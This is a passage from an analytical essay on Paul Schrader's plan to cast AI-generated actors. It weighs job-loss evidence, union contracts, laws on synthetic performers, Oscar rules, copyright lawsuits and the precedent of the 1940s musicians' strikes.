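Survey evidence on the wider industry is limited. In a New Zealand pilot study, researchers interviewed ten people from creative businesses, including film makers and musicians. The interviewees worried about losing paid roles but could not identify one that AI had displaced, according to Massey University's *Pilot study shows generative AI use in creative industries impacts entry-level roles*, though so few interviews could easily miss such losses. An older report by the Animation Guild, a Hollywood union, forecast that AI would affect 118,500 film,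 television and animation jobs by 2026, or 21.4% of the total, according to *AI may disrupt over 20% of US film, TV jobs by 2026*. The forecast is hard to check even now that 2026 is nearly over, because "affect" could mean anything from dismissal to new software.

### Whether musicians were hit first

Schrader told The Playlist, "Musicians are getting hit first. Then actors." Little income data supports the claim about musicians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish an annual wage for them. Music was one of the examples that led Makridis to study the market for artists, according to ASU W. P. Carey's *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), but the study pools artistic occupations and finds no general fall in earnings.

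Streaming figures suggest the damage to musicians was small at first. In late 2025 the French service Deezer said AI-generated songs made up about a third of the tracks it received each day but only about 0.5% of listening. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to plays, so at that rate a musician earning $1,000 from such a service would have lost about $5 to AI songs. People who write background music for advertisements and videos are in more danger, because their customers often want cheap music that fits the length. Streaming figures don't cover their work.

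A December 2024 forecast comes closer to Schrader's view. CISAC, an international body for organisations that collect royalties, predicted that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028. But the two figures are nearly the same, and the audiovisual group consists mainly of writers and directors. CISAC also has an interest in stronger copyright protection. On the evidence so far, illustrators were most clearly the first artists hit.

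### Advice for film students

Schrader asked in his May keynote, "What do we have film schools for?" According to Westfield, he said that if he ran one, he would hire "a bunch of techies", because schools would not keep their students by showing them old movies. He had already warned younger filmmakers that they could not count on finishing their careers in the business he knew.

He has a point about entry-level jobs. A video editor told Otis College that there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, only talk of "great tools" to use instead. This seems to conflict with the college's report, which found that AI replaces tasks and not workers, since someone would once have had that job. The researchers say entry-level roles are not yet disappearing on a large scale, but they worry about losing them because assistants learn by sitting next to experienced people.

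Schrader's alternative is less convincing. Software that students learn in their first year may be obsolete by graduation. Schrader studied film at UCLA and wrote a book about Ozu, Bresson and Dreyer. His experiments with ChatGPT depended on knowing which of ten ideas were good, and a student who had learned only the tools would struggle to choose.

### Whether cheaper films would create more work

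Erwin takes the opposite view from Schrader. TheWrap reports that he replies "What jobs?" to people in Los Angeles who fear for their jobs. He thinks high costs threaten more jobs than AI does, and that studios will approve more productions if each one is cheaper.

His own work offers some support. The first season of *House of David* was shot in Greece, but part of the second was shot in Los Angeles. A director on that season told the Miami Herald that episodes cost less than $5 million each, while studios had expected $12 million to $15 million. *Moses* was shot with Kingsley and a crew of 100 on a soundstage in Culver City. TheWrap's figure of 600 people employed in Los Angeles may include everyone who worked before and after the shoot. But a week's work for 100 people is much less than six months' work for the same number. Erwin also now has an Amazon-backed company that rents out this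 kind of production.

Whether his argument works for actors depends on how many more films get made. Suppose an industry makes 100 films a year, each with 40 actors working ten days. That is 400 actor-days per film and 40,000 a year. Erwin says his methods can cut costs to less than 30% of the usual amount. At 30%, the same money would pay for about 333 films.

| Actor-days per film | Films needed to keep 40,000 actor-days | Actor-days if the industry makes 333 films |
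|---|---|---|
| 400 (no cut) | 100 | About 133,000 |
| 200 (half) | 200 | About 66,700 |
| 133 (a third) | 300 | About 44,400 |
| 80 (a fifth) | 500 | About 26,700 |
| 0 (all-AI) | No number is enough | 0 |

If total spending stays the same, actors gain work whenever their days per film fall by a smaller percentage than the cost per film. Erwin also says productions can be three to five times faster. If actors' days per film fall by the same factor, his figures work out to anything from an 11% gain in total acting days to a 33% loss.

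Even the better result assumes that studios spend the savings on more films and that people watch them. Viewers don't have enough time, or cinemas enough screens, for three times as many films. No boom had appeared by late 2026, and spending on production was still falling. Erwin could still be right in a few years, since the methods are new and he refuses to replace his leads. But his argument can't support Schrader's plan, because films without actors create no acting jobs, however many studios make.

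## Whether AI in film can be stopped

The last of Schrader's claims about AI is that "you can't stop it". The A.V. Club put this down to his "life-long Calvinist determinism". The remarks the press quoted contain no argument for it, but the best case for his view probably runs like this:

1. The tools exist, and nobody can uninvent them.
2. Some producers gain by using them.
3. No union, government or court can bind every producer.
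4. So some producers will make films with AI actors.

The premises are hard to dispute. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Wan 2.2, a video model that anyone can download and run, and no court order could now remove it from every private computer. The second premise is true at least of very cheap films.

But this conclusion is only that *some* producers will make films with AI actors. Suppose there are 1,000 producers, and each has a 1% chance of making one this year, whatever anyone else says and independently of the others. The chance that at least one producer does so is above 99.99%, but the expected number is only ten. Nobody could stop the practice altogether, but about 99% of producers would still hire people.

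"Stop it" can mean stopping the invention, stopping a particular use of it, or setting the terms on which people use it. Schrader is right that nobody can stop the invention. His argument also shows that nobody can stop every use, but it leaves open whether a use could become rare, expensive or disreputable. It has no bearing on the terms, such as who has to consent and who gets paid. Film piracy fits all three premises, since the tools exist, some people gain and nobody can catch everyone. Yet studios still earn billions from paying customers, because the law and convenient legal services limit piracy.

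### Who agrees with him

Many of Schrader's opponents object to AI on personal or moral grounds rather than disputing his prediction. Guillermo del Toro told NPR in October 2025 that he would rather die than use generative AI. The director Danny Boyle said during the same Venice festival that AI "shouldn't replace jobs", according to a headline in The Playlist. Del Toro was talking about his own films and Boyle about what ought to happen, so both could be right even if Schrader's prediction comes true. Far Out's *Why are older directors so excited about AI?* calls it "wrong, full stop" to stick one's neck out for "an art-ending technology". That is also a moral judgement, and it doesn't depend on whether the technology can be stopped.

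Inevitability is a poor excuse. Even if somebody was always going to make a crime drama with AI actors, it matters how soon that happens, how many people follow, and whether the first to do it is an unknown or the writer of *Taxi Driver*. Believing the prediction can also help make it come true, because investors who think AI actors are inevitable will fund them early, and actors who think so may accept worse terms.

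The people closest to Schrader's view tend to work with the technology. At the conference where he gave his May keynote, Albie Hecht, a former president of film and television at Nickelodeon, advised people to learn AI quickly and "use it as a tool before it uses you as a tool". Kay (2026), in *Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference*, also quotes the producer Lori McCreary, who said that asking writers whether they used AI "isn't even the right question anymore" because so much of it is built into ordinary software. She still wanted industry standards, and contracts that state whether and how somebody used AI.

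The unions take a similar position. TheWrap says no union could negotiate an outright ban, and SAG-AFTRA did not get one. RedShark News reports that SAG-AFTRA's leaders expect their new contract to confine synthetic performers to a few edge cases. IATSE, the union for film crews, accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as they don't lose their jobs to it, according to Hannan. At a 2025 panel that SAG-AFTRA reported on, Sam Wheeler of the Writers Guild of America East asked whether software that has never had its heart broken could surprise an audience. This is a reason to prefer human work, but it won't deter producers who don't mind if a film is predictable.

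Some directors have also organised to seek terms for how AI is used. Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, helped found the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025. The group said it wanted shared standards on consent, pay and jobs, and was not rejecting AI outright. Its members can accept that AI is here to stay and still think Schrader gives up too early.

### The union contract

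Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement, a producer who wanted to use a synthetic performer had to notify the union and bargain over any appropriate payment. The producer had to negotiate, but did not have to reach a deal. The 2026 agreement kept this duty and added several commitments, which the Association of Talent Agents summarises:

- Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances".
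- They say they "do not intend" to use a synthetic in a human role that a human would otherwise play, unless it adds "significant additional value".
- They must follow a strict schedule for notice and bargaining.
- If they break these promises, the union can go to arbitration, and the damages may exceed what a human performer would have earned.

The agreement doesn't define "significant additional value", and an arbitrator might interpret it broadly. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers usually want synthetic performers for action too dangerous or physically impossible for a person, or for characters who are themselves artificial. He expects a dispute to take about a month, which is a long time for a production with a crew on hold. He also thinks the vagueness helps the union, because a company that can't predict the ruling may not take the risk.

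Before the talks, people expected the union to demand what insiders called the "Tilly Tax". A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund whatever a member would have earned in the role. The studios refused. Such a tax would hardly have stopped a film like Schrader's, because minimum pay for three leads, about $52,000, is 7% of the $750,000 budget in the earlier example. The open-ended damages are a stronger deterrent, at least for companies the contract covers.

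The 2023 agreement already required the performer's consent for a digital replica. The 2026 agreement also sets a minimum payment, at the day performer's rate, for a replica of someone the producer hasn't hired for the film. It adds residuals, the payments actors get when a film is reused. During a strike, producers can't use any replica that requires consent if the performer could refuse to work. The summary lists no similar ban for synthetics. That could matter a lot in 2030, when the contract expires and the union's main leverage is again the threat of a strike.

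None of this binds a company that has not signed. Most independent producers sign because they want union actors, and SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for anyone who hasn't. A producer who needs no actors has no such reason. For *Three Guns at Dawn*, the contract's effect would depend on who makes the film and whether anyone acts in it:

| Production | Does the contract apply? | Likely effect |
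|---|---|---|
| Netflix or another studio that has signed | Yes | Notice, bargaining and a real risk of damages |
| An independent company with no actors | No | None |
| An independent company with one union actor as a brother's voice | Yes, to the whole film | That brother is not a synthetic performer, but the other two are |
| An independent company with non-union actors | No | None |

The contract therefore gives Schrader a perverse incentive to hire no actors at all, because he has to justify using AI for the other two brothers only if he hires a union actor to play one.

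If Netflix still owns the script and wanted to make the film this way, it could argue that no human would "otherwise" play the brothers, because the casting had failed. The union could reply that Schrader himself admitted less famous performers were available. Schrader's other reason is curiosity about the technology, which accounts for his interest in the experiment without showing what a synthetic policeman would add to the film.

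The American directors' and writers' guilds, to which Schrader belongs, generally allow members to work only for companies that have signed their contracts, so a producer may have to sign those contracts to employ him. Under the guilds' 2023 agreements, AI can't be a credited writer or take over a director's duties. Schrader wrote the script and plans to direct, so these rules wouldn't stop him from using AI actors.

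### What the law covers

US legislators have concentrated on advertisements and on copies of real people.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Effect on *Three Guns at Dawn* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's synthetic performer law | In force since 9 June 2026 | Labels in advertisements | None |
| California's SB 1050 | Signed 16 September 2026 | Labels in advertisements | Probably none |
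| California's AB 2602 | Signed September 2024 | Contracts for replicas of performers | None, unless a brother is a replica of a hired actor |
| California's AB 1836 | Signed September 2024 | Replicas of dead performers | None, unless a brother copies one |
| NO FAKES Act | A bill in Congress | Replicas of any real person | None, even if Congress passes it, unless a brother copies someone |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Labels on realistic generated content | Probably a short notice in Europe |

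Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) calls New York's law the first of its kind in the country. The law applies even if an advertisement misleads nobody, but the penalties in the New York State Senate text are only $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Advertisers are liable only if they actually know that the performer is synthetic, and the newspaper or channel that runs the advertisement is not liable.

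California also enacted a law, twelve days after Schrader's announcement reached the press. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050* (2026), an analysis for legislators, had noted in June that existing law did not address synthetic performers, and gave Tilly Norwood as the leading example. The state senate had passed the bill by 38 votes to none. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026) presents the law as a protection for workers in the creative industry, although it only requires a label. The label would help actors if it deterred advertisers from using synthetic performers, and the polls on AI actors in advertisements suggest it might.

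California's law applies only when an advertisement uses a synthetic performer prominently, but it includes generated voices, according to *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next*, a comparison by the law firm Greenspoon Marder from before the signing. The law may also let private parties sue. An early version exempted advertisements for films on the same condition as New York's, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. If the final text kept that exemption, Schrader's trailer needs no label in either state.

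The laws on replicas do affect what a film can show. SAG-AFTRA says AB 1836 removed earlier exemptions for film and television, so Schrader would need the estate's consent to give the corrupt policeman a dead star's face. AB 2602 makes some contract terms unenforceable, such as a vague clause that lets a producer use a replica in place of the actor's own work when the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union. Both laws protect only real people. The law firm Proskauer says AB 2602 defines a replica as "readily identifiable", which excludes an invented brother who doesn't resemble a real person.

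The NO FAKES Act has the same gap. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in April 2025. It would give everyone in the country a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, which could last up to 70 years after their death. That would help actors who are replicated in films they never made, but not those who lose parts to AI characters that aren't based on a real person.

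Legislators may have avoided films partly because the US Supreme Court has treated them as protected speech since 1952. A law that told a director which fictional characters may appear in a drama would probably fail a court challenge, though one that required a factual label on a shampoo advertisement has a fair chance of surviving. Hilfer (2026), in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, warns that a presidential order has left it unclear whether federal law will override even the existing state laws.

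The EU's AI Act has no exemption for films, but it treats art leniently. It requires people who publish a "deep fake" to disclose it, and defines one as generated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The film's three brothers resemble no existing person, but the film could still qualify because it shows the streets of Los Angeles. For an evidently fictional work, the Act requires only a notice that doesn't spoil the viewing. A line in the credits would probably be enough and would cost almost nothing.

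### Awards, festivals and distributors

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences can't stop a film from being made, but it can deny it an award. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits the acting awards to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requires screenplays to be human-authored. The Academy can also ask a production how it used AI. Tilly Norwood's Instagram account had announced "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" two months before the rules, according to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026).

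The rule would bar *Three Guns at Dawn* from acting nominations but not from the other categories. AI tools remain acceptable in visual effects, sound and editing, according to The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars*. Schrader could still compete for the screenplay award, since by all accounts he wrote the script himself. "The Collection Agency", the story ChatGPT outlined for him, would be a harder case. Hannan points out that many films never compete for Oscars, and that the acting rule does little for extras and minor players, who would not have won one anyway. Hannan wants the Emmys, the Golden Globes and the British film awards to adopt similar rules.

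Festivals have no common policy. Tribeca premiered *Dreams of Violets* in 2026, while Credo 23, a festival founded by the actor and director Justine Bateman, accepts no films made with generative AI. If one festival rejects a film, its director can apply to another, so these policies would affect the prestige of Schrader's film more than whether it gets made.

Distributors and cinemas have more power, because a film that nobody shows earns nothing. Under its guidance, Netflix would have to approve a wholly generated cast in writing. In February 2026 AMC, the largest American cinema chain, declined to show an AI-generated short, *Thanksgiving Day*, after an online outcry, although the film had won a contest whose prize was a run in cinemas. But other chains agreed to show *Gods Don't Give Gifts* that December. Kay reports that several buyers at Cannes thought the price of the hybrid thriller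 *Bitcoin* was high and wanted to see the finished film first, even though it had a famous cast. Schrader could expect buyers to be at least as cautious about his film.

One route combines generated images with union labour. According to *We Need to Talk about Film Directors and Their Relationship with AI* (2026), *On This Day… 1776*, a series from Darren Aronofsky's AI studio, has entirely generated images but apparently used SAG-AFTRA members for the voices. Using union labour did not win over critics, who attacked how the series looked.

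### The lawsuits

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery did the same that September. The three companies also sued MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the video generator Hailuo. They accuse the AI companies of training on their films and generating their characters without permission. Three artists had already sued Midjourney and other image companies in January 2023, including Karla Ortiz, who has designed characters for Marvel films. In August 2024, a judge let the artists' main copyright claims go ahead.

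The studios are not trying to abolish the technology. In December 2025, while it was suing Midjourney for allegedly taking its characters, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of them to OpenAI for the Sora video model. The deal excluded actors' faces and voices. It fell through when OpenAI withdrew Sora the following spring.

Early American rulings on AI training are mixed. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company then settled with authors for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. In the same week as the Anthropic ruling, another judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training would often be unlawful if the results flooded the market for the originals. Both cases concerned text, and a court could treat films differently.

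If the studios won every case, AI companies would have to pay for footage or use only footage they had licensed. Moonvalley, an American company, already sells a video model that it says it trained only on licensed material. Schrader might pay more per second or have to change models, but he could still make the film.

Actors would not necessarily get any of the money. Studios usually own the copyright in a film, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that an actress had no separate copyright in her performance. Under SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement, a producer who sells performances to an outside company to train a publicly available AI system must notify the union and, if asked, discuss payment, "if any". The 2023 agreement contained the same words, so actors still had no guaranteed share three years later, despite the progress in AI.

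Lawsuits over likeness are a more direct threat to an individual film. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the company Lovo, saying it had sold copies of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a New York judge dismissed most of their federal claims but let claims under the state's likeness and consumer protection laws proceed. A few months later a Scottish actor, Briony Monroe, said Tilly Norwood resembled her, which Particle6 denied. If a viewer recognised himself in the sex offender of *Three Guns at Dawn*, he would have good reason to sue. California's SB 683, covered in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*, makes it easier to get a quick court order. A judge could then delay the release until Schrader changed the face, which might take him a few weeks with AI.

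Careful records would help in such a case. Nik Kleverov, the director of *Critterz*, told the May conference that his company logs every prompt to show that it did not refer to existing titles. Schrader could likewise log his descriptions of faces.

### The cinema musicians

Before sound films, musicians played live in cinemas, from a lone pianist to an orchestra in the big city theatres. After *The Jazz Singer* became a hit in 1927, cinemas bought loudspeakers and dismissed their musicians. About 22,000 American musicians lost cinema work within a few years, according to their union, the American Federation of Musicians, while recording soundtracks created only a few hundred jobs.

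The union appealed to the public through its Music Defense League, which spent roughly half a million dollars around 1930 on newspaper advertisements against "canned music". Some showed a robot playing a harp or grinding out tunes, and readers could send in a coupon to demand live musicians. The campaign failed because audiences liked the talkies, which also saved cinema owners money, and neither group had money for an orchestra during the Depression.

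The musicians did better when they withheld their labour. On 1 August 1942 the union's new president, James Petrillo, stopped members from making records, because jukeboxes and radio stations were using records in place of live bands. Record companies released recordings they had stockpiled and made new ones with singers, who did not belong to the union, backed by choirs instead of orchestras. Decca gave in after about a year. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944, after Petrillo had refused President Roosevelt's request to end the ban.

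The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on expensive ones. The union used the money to pay musicians to give free public concerts. Congress outlawed such payments to union-run funds in 1947. After another recording ban in 1948, the two sides set up a fund under an independent trustee, which still exists.

The musicians never stopped recorded sound, which supports Schrader's view of inventions. Their history also shows that a union can win terms from an industry that has already adopted an invention, but those terms came about seventeen years after *The Jazz Singer* and did not restore the cinema jobs. The actors have moved faster, winning a clause on synthetic performers in 2023, before the studios were using any.

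Schrader could afford a similar royalty. By the earlier estimate, his film would break even at $3 million in ticket sales, and a 1% levy on that would be $30,000. The money could pay for some theatre work for actors, but the levy would not make him hire any.

An appeal to the public might work better than it did in 1930. Viewers wanted talking pictures, whereas AI actors are mainly attractive to producers, and polls so far suggest that audiences prefer human actors.

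The strike is the least encouraging part of the comparison for actors. Record companies needed musicians for every new record, so the ban eventually hurt the companies. A company with a trained video model can generate new performances even if every actor in the country is on strike. Equity, the British actors' union, announced in December 2025 that more than 99% of members voting in a consultative ballot were willing to refuse digital scanning on set. That puts pressure on producers who want replicas, but producers can invent three brothers without scanning anyone.

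A strike would still hurt the big studios, because they need human actors for almost everything else they make, and the union could demand better terms on synthetic actors as a condition of going back to work. It would not affect a company that made only *Three Guns at Dawn*, but it might affect Schrader himself, because he has other films to cast with human actors, any of whom can turn him down.
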